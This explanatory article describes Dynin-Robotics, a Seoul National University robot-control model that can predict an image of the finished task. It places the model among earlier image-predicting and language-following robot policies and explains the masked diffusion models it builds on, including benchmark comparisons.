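# Dynin-Robotics, a robot-control model that predicts an image of the finished task

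## What Dynin-Robotics is and how such systems work

Dynin-Robotics is a neural network that controls a robot arm. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and produces a series of movements meant to carry out the instruction. It can also generate a picture of how the scene should look once the task is complete, and use that picture to guide the movements. Jaeyoung Do's AIDAS Lab at Seoul National University in South Korea built the system, and Hoeun Lee led the project.

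The team tested Dynin-Robotics on a Franka Research 3, a research robot arm, which had to move fruit, sort colored cubes and stack them. Averaged over four task conditions, Dynin-Robotics succeeded 78.4% of the time, compared with 76.9% for π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence, 73.6% for Cosmos Policy, 73.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 and 71.1% for Mimic-Video. Its lead over π0.5 is small, at 1.5 percentage points, equivalent to three extra successes in 200 attempts, and the ranking of the models changes from one task to the next.

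The four rival models are built in two ways. π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 turn images and an instruction into movements. Cosmos Policy and Mimic-Video are adapted from models trained to generate video. Dynin-Robotics is an attempt to build a single network that can both follow instructions and predict what a scene will look like.

### Publication and release

The team posted its paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2026, and press coverage followed in October. WATTBA's Dutch news story *Robot-AI uit Seoul stelt zich eerst voor hoe het eruit gaat zien* (roughly, "Robot AI from Seoul first imagines how it will look") explains the work in plain language and cites another October story on the science-news site Tech Xplore. WATTBA also reports that the team will present the work in December at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. This information comes from the press rather than the conference,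 so the paper's acceptance is best treated as unconfirmed.

Besides the paper, the team says it has released one checkpoint, which is a saved copy of what a network has learned up to some point in its training. The team saved this one at the end of pretraining, in which the network learned from about 1.3 million recordings of robots at work, drawn from 48 datasets. The robot-arm scores come from separate versions, one for each test setting, which the team made by training the pretrained network further on recordings from that setting. This second stage is called post-training, and anyone hoping to reproduce the 78.4% score would have to repeat it on the released checkpoint.

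WATTBA reports that the researchers want to test more objects, tasks and environments, then look at uses in warehouses and factories, and eventually at robots that assist surgeons. The physical tests so far cover one arm in one workspace, conditions quite different from those in an operating theater.

### Learning from recordings

A robot's policy is the part of the system that turns observations and an instruction into movements. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a series of steps, such as finding the apple, computing its position, moving the gripper there and closing it. This works well in a factory where the apple is always in the same place, but badly on a cluttered table, where a cup may half hide the apple and the next instruction may be to pick up a banana.

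The alternative is to learn the policy from demonstrations. Typically, a person repeatedly steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's commands at each moment. Engineers then train a neural network to produce the recorded commands from the recorded images. If the training works, the network also gives sensible commands for an apple in a spot where no demonstrator put one.

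Such a policy learns only from demonstrations, so it may be unprepared for situations they don't include. If the gripper clips the edge of the bowl and tips it over, but no recording contains a tipped bowl, the network hasn't been trained for what to do next. Small errors can also add up, since each slightly wrong movement takes the arm a little further from the situations in the recordings. This is one reason researchers want so much data and pool recordings from dozens of laboratories with different robots.

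A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Builders usually start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Such a network already links the word "apple" to the look of an apple, so it mainly needs to learn movements from the robot recordings. The Seoul team started from Dynin-Omni, a general-purpose model for text, images, video and speech. Dynin-Omni generates its output by masked diffusion, which means it starts with every item hidden and fills them in over several passes.

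### Seven numbers for one movement

At each moment, the network has to produce only seven numbers, which make up one action. Three give the movement of the gripper through space (left or right, forward or back, up or down), three give its rotation, and the last gives how far the gripper should be open. The Franka arm also has seven joints, but the numbers don't correspond to them. A separate controller works out how each joint must turn to bring the gripper where it should go.

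For "put the apple in the bowl", the early actions would mostly move the arm forward and down with the gripper open. The first six numbers would then stay close to zero while the seventh changes to close the fingers on the apple. After that, the arm would lift, move sideways and lower a little, and the seventh number would change back to open the gripper.

Dynin-Robotics represents these numbers as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Language models have long done the same with text, where a token is a word or part of one. In Dynin-Robotics, a token can represent a piece of text, a patch of an image or one number in an action, and each kind has its own block of the vocabulary.

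The software turns a number into a token by rounding it. Suppose that in the recordings the gripper's sideways movement per action ranges from 2 centimeters left to 2 centimeters right. If that range is divided into 256 equal bins, the number the team used in pretraining, each bin is about 0.16 millimeters wide. A movement of 1 centimeter to the right falls into bin 192, counting from zero, and is represented by that bin's token. To convert the token back into a movement, the software uses the middle of the bin, which is 1.008 centimeters. The rounding error is less than a tenth of a millimeter, which is too small to matter when handling an apple.

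Once words, pictures and movements are all tokens, predicting any of them means choosing the right item from a list for each empty position, so a single network can do several jobs. For example, a recording of someone putting an apple in a bowl contains a one-sentence instruction, a series of camera images and a series of actions. If the actions are hidden, the network can learn to predict them, as a policy does. If the final image is hidden, it can learn to predict how the finished task looks. It can also learn to predict the next camera image from the current one and the actions, or to work out the instruction from the images alone. The team trained Dynin-Robotics on all four kinds of prediction.

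### Chunks and replanning

Computing one action at a time would be slow, so many policies predict several consecutive actions together, called an action chunk. In the team's speed tests, a chunk held five actions of seven numbers each, or 35 tokens. The real arm performed 15 actions per second, so five actions lasted a third of a second, and a ten-second task would need 30 five-action chunks.

After carrying out a chunk, the robot takes a new camera image and the network computes the next chunk from it. This replanning lets the arm correct itself. If the apple rolls away while the gripper approaches, the next image shows the apple in its new place and the next chunk can move the arm there. Until then, the arm continues toward the old place because the five actions are already fixed. A robot can react faster by replanning after only the first action of each chunk, but the network then has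 to compute a full chunk for every action. If computing a chunk takes longer than carrying it out, the arm may have to stop and wait.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually evaluate a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task complete. An attempt at "put the apple in the bowl" succeeds if the apple is in the bowl at the end. Dropping the apple a centimeter short counts as a failure, just like never touching it. The success rate also doesn't reflect how quickly or smoothly the robot completed the task.

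The headline figure of 78.4% is the unweighted average of four such rates, one for each task condition. It reflects the combined effect of the network, the recordings it learned from and the way its builders trained it. Because each competing model had its own training method, the team treats differences between models as descriptive. A higher score for Dynin-Robotics does not by itself show that the predicted image, or any other single component, caused the difference.

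### Choosing a movement directly, or picturing the result first

In the earlier apple example, the camera shows a table with an apple, a banana, a cup and a bowl. With the direct method, action-only decoding, the network receives this image and the instruction and fills in the 35 action tokens. Any work of deciding which object the instruction means and where it should end up happens in the same calculation that produces the movement.

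In goal-guided decoding, the network first generates a goal image from the instruction and the camera image at the start of the task. The goal image shows the same table with the apple now in the bowl. The network then generates the action tokens from the goal image, the instruction and the current camera image.

Predicting an image of the finished task is most clearly useful when the instruction is indirect. WATTBA gives an example from the team's simulated tests, in which the instruction asks for the flower that stands for love. The instruction doesn't describe a movement or even a color. If the network can generate a picture of the task completed with the right flower, it has already identified which flower is meant, and the arm only has to move so that the table matches the picture. The demonstrations provide plenty of examples for learning that second step.

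Using a goal image also has drawbacks. The image can be wrong, showing the banana in the bowl instead of the apple, and so direct the policy to the wrong object. It can be too specific, showing the apple on the left side of the bowl when the right side would satisfy the instruction just as well. It contains no information about how to grip the apple without knocking it over, and it takes time to generate. The team's own simulated comparisons had mixed results on whether the goal image improves the robot's movements.

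The picture is optional, although WATTBA describes it as something the model always makes before it moves. The same trained network can run with or without it, which makes those comparisons possible. The network can also score several versions of an action chunk and switch to another if it is clearly better, so the article has some basis for likening the system to a chess player who tries out a few moves mentally before choosing one. But the versions differ only in some of their tokens and cover a fraction of a second of movement, so the system looks ahead much less than a chess player does.

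### What "imagines" means here

Press accounts often say that such systems "imagine" or "dream", but these words cover several different techniques. The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination*, an article from Harvard University, uses "imagination" for a system that generates short video clips of possible futures, drawing on what a model has learned from internet video. The researchers taught robots tasks such as ripping a piece of tape and wiping a table. The clips show how a robot should act in a new task, so they include the movement as well as its result.

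Dynin-Robotics predicts an image of the finished task by generating image tokens. A separate component, the image tokenizer, converts a camera image into a grid of tokens, each representing a patch of the picture. To make a goal image, the network starts with an empty grid and fills it with the tokens that its training makes most probable, given the first camera image and the instruction. In the apple example, most of the grid should stay much the same because the table and the cup have not moved. The patches where the apple lay should show bare table, and some patches inside the bowl should show apple.

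The network fills the grid from patterns in its training recordings. It does not simulate gravity or contact, and nothing guarantees that the arm can produce the scene in the picture. The same is true of the model's other kind of visual prediction, next-frame prediction, which shows the scene a moment later instead of the finished task. For example, after the arm moves toward the apple, the predicted frame might show the gripper slightly closer to it. A model that predicts how a scene changes in this way is called a world model, though the term can suggest more than that.

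The network passes the goal image's tokens straight to the step that produces the movements. The tokens have to be converted into pixels only when a person wants to see the predicted image.

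## Image-predicting and language-following robots, 2017 to early 2026

Dynin-Robotics, a model from a team in Seoul, combines two lines of research that developed largely separately. In one, a robot predicts camera images and uses them to choose its movements. In the other, a network that already connects words with pictures learns to output movements too. Later models have outscored the older systems described here, but Dynin-Robotics reuses several of those systems' ideas.

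### Choosing a push by its predicted result

*Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016), which appeared at a robotics conference in 2017, describes a robot arm that pushed objects without any instruction in words. A person clicked on a point in the camera image, such as the cap of a bottle, and then on the spot where that point should end up. The system had to find a push that would take it there.

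Ten robot arms collected the training data without demonstrations, making 50,000 pushing attempts with randomly chosen movements in bins of 10 to 20 objects. A network learned from these recordings to predict the next few camera images, given the two latest images, the gripper's position and the arm's upcoming commands. It made each prediction by moving the pixels of the previous image, estimating how likely each pixel was to move to each nearby position.

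Those estimates let the computer try out a push before the arm made it. Let P_t(s) be the probability that the clicked point is at position s after t steps. At the start, P_0 is 1 at the clicked pixel and 0 everywhere else. Each step then spreads the probability over new positions:

P_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s P_t(s) · F_t(s → s′)

Here F_t(s → s′) is the network's estimate of the probability that whatever is at s will move to s′ under the push being considered. The push's score is the probability at the target position after three steps, or about 0.8 seconds of movement.

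The search for a high-scoring push went like this:

1. The system drew 40 candidate pushes at random and scored each one.
2. It kept the ten best, drew 40 new candidates that resembled them, and repeated this until it had scored four rounds.
3. The arm carried out the first movement of the best candidate.
4. The system took a new image, found the clicked point in it and searched again, now with a single round of 20 candidates so that it could keep up with the arm.

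The tasks were simple, the images were 64 pixels wide, and the test objects did not appear in the training data. On average, the clicked point started 5.10 pixels from its target and ended 2.52 pixels away. A simple rule that moved the gripper in a straight line toward the target, correcting itself along the way, left the point 3.19 pixels away. The method failed when the arm blocked the camera's view of the object, because the system then lost the clicked point and moved the arm to the target instead of the object.

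The predictions of Finn and Levine's network depended on the planned movement, which makes it an early world model for robots. Candidate reranking in Dynin-Robotics follows the same steps in the same order, proposing actions, predicting the result of each and picking among them. Finn and Levine's robot could not take instructions in words, however, and it predicted less than a second ahead.

### Generating the future first

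UniPi, introduced in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reversed the order by generating a video of the whole task before working out the movements. One model generated the video from the first camera image and a written instruction. A second, smaller network, called an inverse-dynamics model, then estimated the action that leads from each frame to the next.

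The video generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. The scene tends to drift in videos from such models, so a table at the end may not match the one at the beginning. To prevent this, the team supplied the real first image as extra input for every frame. The model first generated a few frames spread across the task and then filled in the ones between them. The inverse-dynamics model turned the finished video into a list of actions, and the robot carried out the whole list without observing the scene again, which saved computation.

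This division of labor lets most of the learning happen on video, which is plentiful on the internet and looks much the same whatever robot appears in it. Only the inverse-dynamics model needs recordings that include a particular robot's commands. In simulated block-moving tasks with instructions absent from training, UniPi put the block in the right place 60.1% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the best of the methods that predicted actions directly.

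The paper also reports a 77.1% success rate for real-world scenes, but no robot carried out the plans. A classifier judged whether the last frame of each generated video showed a completed task. The most realistic videos could take a minute to generate, which was another obstacle.

SuSIE, introduced by Black, Nakamoto and colleagues in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), predicts a single image instead of a video. The team treated a robot task as a kind of photo editing. They further trained InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a photo according to a written request, on robot recordings and about 75,000 clips of people handling objects. Given the current camera image and an instruction to put a bell pepper in a bowl, the model produces a subgoal image, which shows how the scene might look a short time later, for example with the gripper around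 the pepper.

A separate policy then moves the arm toward the subgoal image. This policy never receives the instruction, so only the image editor interprets language. After a fixed number of steps, the editor makes a new subgoal image from the latest camera image, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on nine tasks with a real robot arm. They compared it with RT-2-X, a language-based model with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had been trained on over ten times as much robot data. They also trained a similar policy to reach more distant goals and gave it a real photo of the finished task.

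| Test setting | RT-2-X | Policy given a real photo of the finished task | SuSIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene and objects | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| New background, bell pepper into a pot or bowl | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| New table surface, some new objects | 75% | 78% | 88% |

The comparison with the photo is directly relevant to Dynin-Robotics, whose goal image also shows the finished task. The pepper is light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. A picture of it in the bowl does not help the robot grip it, but a picture of the next stage does, because it shows the gripper in position around the pepper. However, the policy with the photo did better at putting an eggplant into a pot, succeeding every time, while SuSIE succeeded 70% of the time.

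Splitting the system in two also meant that the image editor had no information about what the policy could do, so it could produce a subgoal that the arm was unable to reach. Black and colleagues found that the policy limited the system's performance more often than the images did.

### A predicted image inside one network

CoT-VLA put both jobs into a single vision-language-action model. The "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the version by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, the intermediate step is a picture. With s_t for the current image, l for the instruction and a_t for an action, the model works in two stages:

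ŝ_{t+n} ~ P(s_{t+n} | s_t, l)

(â_t, …, â_{t+m}) ~ P(a_t, …, a_{t+m} | s_t, l, ŝ_{t+n})

In the first stage, the network generates a subgoal image of the scene n frames ahead. In the second, it uses that image as an extra input to generate a chunk of ten actions. The robot carries out the chunk, takes a new picture and starts again. The first stage needs no record of robot commands, so the network could also learn it from ordinary videos of people cooking or moving objects. The network produces the image tokens one after another and the action tokens all at once.

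On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, CoT-VLA averaged 81.1% success in early 2025, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, an open model that doesn't generate a subgoal image. Because the two models also differ in other ways, Zhao and colleagues tested their own network by adding components one at a time. On the two groups of LIBERO tasks they used for this test, adding the subgoal image raised success beyond the level reached with chunking and simultaneous action prediction. It also made the model about seven times slower on average, because the network had to generate 256 image tokens before producing any movement.

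The team then tested how much image quality mattered. On two unfamiliar tasks, they replaced the generated subgoal images with real ones from a demonstration. Success rose from 20% to 60% on one task and from 0% to 40% on the other. With only five attempts per condition, each rise amounts to two extra successes.

This result is compatible with SuSIE, where generated pictures did better than a real photo. The photo showed the end of the task, while the generated pictures showed the next stage. Together, the two experiments suggest that a predicted picture helps most when it is correct and shows a scene the arm can soon reach.

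*ACoT-VLA* (2026) argues that subgoal images and written plans are too indirect to convey the detail that precise movement requires. Its model instead generates a rough series of actions and then refines it. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) describes the gains reported until then from written reasoning as limited and inconsistent. In its experiments, generating reasoning and actions in the same one-token-at-a-time process lowered success by 4.2 percentage points. When the effects of the robot's actions changed, success fell about as much with reasoning learned purely by imitation (32.0 points) as without it (31.6 points). The paper's remedy was to predict the actions in parallel and then train the model further with rewards for completing tasks.

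### Movements as a kind of text

Research on language-following robots began as a response to a shortage of data. No collection of robot recordings will ever include every object a person might mention, but the web contains pictures and descriptions of nearly all of them. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, have learned from billions of such examples. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a model could control a robot directly.

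The Google DeepMind team wrote movements as text. Each action became a string of eight whole numbers, seven for the movement and gripper and one to signal the end of the task. The team trained the model to answer with this string when asked what the robot should do. They kept ordinary web examples in the training data, which helped the model retain what it had learned before.

On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as its much smaller predecessor, RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded roughly twice as often as the next best models. It could also act on requests that did not appear in the robot recordings, such as picking up the bag that was about to fall off the table. This required the model to recognize which bag was about to fall and apply a picking movement it had already learned.

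Brohan and colleagues reported that the web data did not extend the robot's physical skills beyond the range of its recordings, and they suggested videos of people as one possible source of new skills. The model was also slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions per second.

### Flow matching, π0, π0.5 and GR00T

Physical Intelligence kept the vision-language model but generated actions differently. In *π0* (2024), the vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate part of the network, the action expert, generates a chunk of actions using a method called flow matching. The action expert outputs continuous numbers, so it doesn't round them into bins.

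Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible action through a series of small corrections. Suppose that x⁰ is an action from a recording and ε is a random number. Training mixes the two in varying proportions:

x^τ = (1 − τ)x⁰ + τε

When τ is 0, the mixture is the recorded action, and when τ is 1, it is pure noise. The direction from the action to the noise is ε − x⁰. The network receives the mixture x^τ, the value of τ, and information about the scene and instruction. From these it estimates the direction v, and training reduces the average squared error:

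L = E‖v(x^τ, τ) − (ε − x⁰)‖²

To produce a new action, the network starts from fresh noise at τ = 1 and moves against the estimated direction in small steps until τ reaches 0.

For example, if a recorded sideways movement is 1 centimeter and the noise value is −0.6, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −0.6 − 1, or −1.6. If a trained network starts at −0.6 and takes ten equal steps, each step subtracts a tenth of −1.6, which adds 0.16. The value goes to −0.44, then −0.28, and reaches 1 at the tenth step. In practice, the estimated direction changes a little between steps, and the network updates every number in the chunk at the same time.

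Flow matching is most useful when a task has more than one good solution. If half the demonstrators went left around a cup and half went right, a network that outputs a single best guess may steer between the two paths and hit the cup. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model that predicted actions by regression (a single best guess for each number) often reached between two pieces of candy instead of for one of them. In flow matching, the early steps move the value toward the middle of the plausible actions. As the noise shrinks, the value gets closer to one solution than the other, and the remaining steps take it there. Different starting noise can lead to different solutions.

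π0.5 followed in April 2025 with the same general plan and much broader training, including web data and recordings from many kinds of robots. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, built a smaller model along the same lines, and their account shows how the parts fit together. The vision-language model first learns to predict actions as compressed tokens, much as RT-2 did. The action network then learns separately by flow matching, using the internal features of the vision-language model as its input. This way the model gets the language knowledge of a token-based system and the smooth output of a continuous one.

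NVIDIA's GR00T-N1, an open model for humanoid robots from March 2025, also pairs a vision-language model with a network that generates actions by flow matching. *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts it and the later GR00T-N1.6 in the same category as π0.5. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, *Cosmos Policy* lists GR00T-N1 at 49.6% and N1.5 at 64.1%, each with 300 demonstrations per task. The Seoul team used N1.6 to control a single arm rather than a humanoid.

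### Policies built on video models

Supporters of video-based policies argue that this training teaches too little about motion. A vision-language model learns from still pictures with text, which can teach it to recognize a cup but don't show the cup sliding, tipping over or spilling when pushed. Pai and colleagues argue that a VLA therefore has to learn how objects move from robot demonstrations, the scarcest and most expensive data in the field. Internet video already shows objects moving, bending and colliding, so a model trained on it should need demonstrations only to learn which commands produce the motion it can already predict. RT-2's lack of new movements fits this argument but doesn't prove that video would supply them.

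The Seoul team's two video-based rivals, Cosmos Policy and Mimic-Video, are both built on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, a 2-billion-parameter model that generates a short video from a starting image and a written description. They differ in how they get actions from it.

Cosmos Policy, from NVIDIA and Stanford University, turns the actions into something that the video model can treat as part of a video. Cosmos-Predict2 works on latent frames, which are compressed grids of numbers that stand for images. The team inserts extra frames into this sequence. For a robot with three cameras, there are eleven:

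- a blank frame that the compression method requires
- the robot's current position and the three current camera images
- the action chunk
- the robot's predicted position and three predicted camera images
- a value, which estimates how well the task will turn out from there

The software makes the action frame by rescaling the numbers in the chunk and copying them until they fill the grid. The model then removes noise from this frame just as it would from a picture, so it needs no new parts, and the software converts the result back into movements. During training, the team varies which frames it hides, so the same network learns to choose actions and to predict and evaluate their results. Dynin-Robotics uses a similar method with tokens.

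When the team trained the same network from random starting values, without the early video training, its average success in simulation fell by 3.9 percentage points. On a real shirt-folding task, its average score fell by 18.7 points, and the arms moved so jerkily that the researchers stopped testing that version for fear of damage. Keeping the video training but removing the extra prediction targets lowered success in simulation by 1.5 points. In these tests, the early video training therefore mattered more than learning to predict images alongside actions.

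In its direct mode, Cosmos Policy generates actions and predictions together, and the robot uses only the actions. In its planning mode, it generates several action chunks, predicts the scene after each one, estimates the value of that scene and picks the chunk with the highest value. This is close to Finn and Levine's method, but uses a learned value instead of a clicked target.

Planning worked only after the team trained the model further on 648 recorded attempts, including failures. Demonstrations almost always end in success, so the original model had little basis for predicting failure. In one test, the robot was about to lose its grip on the slider of a plastic bag, but the model predicted that it would hold on. After this training, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult two-armed tasks, but each action chunk took around five seconds to compute.

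Mimic-Video, the work of Pai and colleagues at the Swiss company mimic robotics and several partner institutions, keeps the actions outside the video model. The team first adapts Cosmos-Predict2 to robot videos. They then freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change, and train a separate action network to use its internal features. To produce an action chunk, the system takes these steps:

1. It gives the video model the latest real frames, the instruction and random noise where the future frames would go.
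2. The video model can remove some of the noise, but the default is to remove none.
3. The system runs the frames through part of the video model and takes the activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.
4. The action network receives these activations and the robot's position, and generates the chunk by flow matching.

The video never has to be watchable, because the activations already contain information about the predicted events while the picture is still noise. In simulated tests with a default setting across all tasks, this shortcut gave the highest average success and the fastest operation. Pai and colleagues suggest that finished videos work less well because they contain kinds of errors that the action network, which was trained on real videos, had not encountered.

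A further experiment partly supports that explanation. When the researchers used features from real recordings of the future instead of generated ones, success was close to perfect, so better predictions would help, as they did for CoT-VLA. But even with real recordings, the estimated actions were most accurate when the video still contained some noise, and errors grew as the video became cleaner. The most useful features for control may arise before the video model generates fine detail.

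Mimic-Video's strongest evidence is how few demonstrations it needed. On LIBERO, its action network needed a tenth of the demonstrations to match the best result of a π0.5-style model the team built for comparison. Both had the same kind of action network and the same robot data, so the comparison isolates the effect of starting from video rather than from still images with text. On a real robot with two humanlike hands, the action network learned package sorting from about an hour and a half of demonstrations.

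However, the π0.5-style model lacked the broad robot training of the real π0.5. Over three groups of LIBERO tasks, Mimic-Video averaged 93.9% and the π0.5-style model 85.9%. The real π0.5 averaged 98.3% on the same three groups, based on figures in *Cosmos Policy*. The training setups differed, but the scores suggest that enough robot data can make up for much of what still images lack. Cosmos Policy averaged 98.5% across all four LIBERO groups, against 96.9% for π0.5, but neither approach was clearly better by early 2026.

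The Seoul team started its design from this unresolved question. Lee and colleagues compared π0.5 with Mimic-Video on two simulated tasks. π0.5 was better at selecting the right fruit, while Mimic-Video was competitive at inserting a flower, especially when the instruction was indirect.

### How current the rival models are

The Seoul team compared Dynin-Robotics with recent systems, though not the newest available. π0.5 dates from April 2025, Mimic-Video from December 2025 and Cosmos Policy from January 2026, so they were between eight and seventeen months old when the Dynin-Robotics paper appeared in September 2026. Physical Intelligence had announced a successor to π0.5, π\*0.6, in November 2025.

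Research on both lines continued through 2026. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026), from March, combines written and visual reasoning. For the visual part, its network learns to match the features of a model that estimates depth, which conveys the layout of the scene. A flow-matching action expert then produces the movements. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026), published in the same month as the Dynin-Robotics paper, cites several other new systems, including GigaWorld-Policy and AHA-WAM, which model scene changes and actions together, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, an open VLA designed to run in real time.

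The Seoul team's robot-arm comparison included none of these, so it leaves open how Dynin-Robotics would compare with the best systems of December 2026.

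## Masked diffusion and the Dynin-Omni model, 2024 to April 2026

Dynin-Robotics uses masked diffusion, as does Dynin-Omni, the model it was built from. The method became practical for large language models in 2024 and 2025, and several robot policies used it before Dynin-Robotics appeared.

### Generating in any order

Most language models generate text from left to right. To write a sequence x of L tokens, the network estimates the probability of the first token, then of the second given the first, and so on:

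p(x) = p(x¹) · p(x² | x¹) · … · p(x^L | x¹, …, x^{L−1})

Each token takes one run of the network, called a pass, and later passes can't change that token. This order suits text, but a picture has no natural first patch, and the seven numbers in a robot action all take effect at once.

Masked diffusion can generate tokens in any order. During training, the software replaces randomly chosen tokens in a complete sequence with a mask token, and the network has to restore them from the visible tokens on either side. The share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all, so the network trains on sequences at every stage of completion.

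To generate output, the software starts with every target token masked, and the network predicts them all at once. The software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the rest again. The network then makes another pass with the kept tokens in its input.

Suppose a network receives images of a robot task and has to work out the instruction, "put the red apple in the blue bowl". It has three passes to fill eight positions. The table shows how this might go, with made-up probabilities and newly kept tokens in bold.

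| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | **put 0.96** | **the 0.93** | apple 0.48 | apple 0.55 | in 0.61 | the 0.70 | bowl 0.41 | bowl 0.66 |
| Pass 2 | put | the | red 0.52 | apple 0.71 | **in 0.78** | **the 0.83** | bowl 0.45 | **bowl 0.80** |
| Pass 3 | put | the | **red 0.88** | **apple 0.97** | in | the | **blue 0.91** | bowl |

Left-to-right generation would have needed eight passes. A single pass would have been even faster, but the network guesses each hidden token separately, so in the first pass it puts "apple" in both places where the word might go and does the same with "bowl". Keeping all eight guesses would give "put the apple apple in the bowl bowl". According to *DiLaDiff* (2026), the main obstacle to generating many tokens at once is that the method treats hidden tokens as independent, although they depend heavily on one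 another.

Making fewer passes also doesn't reduce the time proportionally. A left-to-right model can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them, which is called key-value caching. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that masked diffusion can't use ordinary caching, because each newly revealed token can affect the calculation at every other position.

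### The training loss

For each training example, the software draws a masking probability t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. If x₀ is the original sequence and x_t the version with masks, the loss is:

L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) · Σᵢ 1[x_tⁱ = mask] · log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | x_t) ]

Here p_θ(x₀ⁱ | x_t) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct token at position i. The factor 1[…] equals 1 for a hidden token and 0 for a visible one, so only hidden tokens add a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is small when the probability is close to 1. The software adds up the penalties and divides by t. E stands for the average over many sequences and values of t.

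For example, suppose t is 0.25 and two of eight tokens are hidden. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.22. They add up to about 0.92, and dividing by 0.25 gives a loss of about 3.7.

Dividing by t compensates for the number of hidden tokens, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains. With eight tokens, a t of 0.25 hides two on average and a t of 0.75 hides six, so without the division the second case would count three times as much as the first. Dividing by t multiplies the two penalties in the first case by 4 and the six in the second by about 1.33, so both cases count as much as eight penalties.

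The 1/t weight also follows from how generation works. When the masking probability falls from t to a slightly lower value s, a token that is still hidden has a (t − s)/t chance of appearing, so hidden tokens appear at a rate of 1/t. With this weight, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. Lowering the loss therefore raises the lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to real data. The loss also equals the ordinary one-token-at-a-time loss averaged over every possible token order.

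*Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that a network with unlimited capacity would reach the same ideal solution under different positive weights. A real network has limited capacity, so the choice of weights may affect which levels of masking it handles best.

### From MDLM to MMaDA

Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) that plain masking worked better for text than earlier results had suggested. Their model, MDLM, never predicts the mask token and copies visible tokens unchanged. These two rules simplify the diffusion training loss to a weighted average of fill-in-the-blank losses, similar to the loss used to train BERT, a well-known model for analyzing text. MDLM's training varies the share of hidden tokens, which BERT's kept fixed, and this variation lets MDLM generate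 text from scratch.

MDLM came within 15–25% of comparable left-to-right models on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about real text. But it was a small research model, so it was still unclear whether the method would work at the size of a useful assistant.

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Before any training on instructions, LLaDA scored 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, compared with 53.1% for Meta's LLaMA3 8B. On MBPP, a programming test, LLaDA scored 38.2% and LLaMA3 scored 47.4%. The two models learned from different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of masked diffusion.

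To test the effect of order, Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o scored 82.7% on next lines and 34.3% on previous lines, while LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, scored 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA's similar accuracy in both directions is useful in robotics, where one network may have to predict an image from an action as well as an action from an image.

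LLaDA also showed that keeping the most confident guesses can lower accuracy. Choosing tokens by confidence instead of at random raised the GSM8K score from 52.3% to 64.7% in the version without instruction training, but lowered it from 72.0% to 12.9% in the instruction-trained version. The instruction training data contained so many end-of-text tokens that the model filled its answers with them. Nie and colleagues solved the problem by generating short blocks from left to right and using confidence only within each block, which gave 73.8%.

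*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA remained behind stronger left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5, and introduces a better successor of the same size. Bie, Cao and colleagues had already scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025).

*MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) extended LLaDA to images by adding an image tokenizer with a vocabulary of 8,192 visual tokens. Each token in an image stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512 by 512 image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. The network uses the same parameters and the same loss, including the 1/t weight, for text and image tokens. Many earlier combined models predicted text from left to right and used a separate diffusion process for images. After this first stage, the team trained MMaDA on written reasoning and then with rewards, including rewards for correct answers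 and for images that matched their descriptions.

### Dynin-Omni

In April 2026, Do's lab released Dynin-Omni, which has about 8 billion parameters and starts from MMaDA's. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Omni*, added speech, image editing and the ability to answer questions about video. The model uses three tokenizers, which stay fixed during training:

- LLaDA's text tokenizer, with about 126,000 tokens
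- MMaDA's image tokenizer, with 8,192 tokens, which also handles video by converting sampled frames one at a time
- a speech tokenizer with 4,096 tokens, which represents each second of speech with 25 of them

As in Dynin-Robotics, the task depends on which tokens are masked. If a picture and a question are visible and the answer is masked, the network answers the question. If a picture and an editing request are visible and a second picture is masked, the network generates the edited picture, which is very close to making a goal image.

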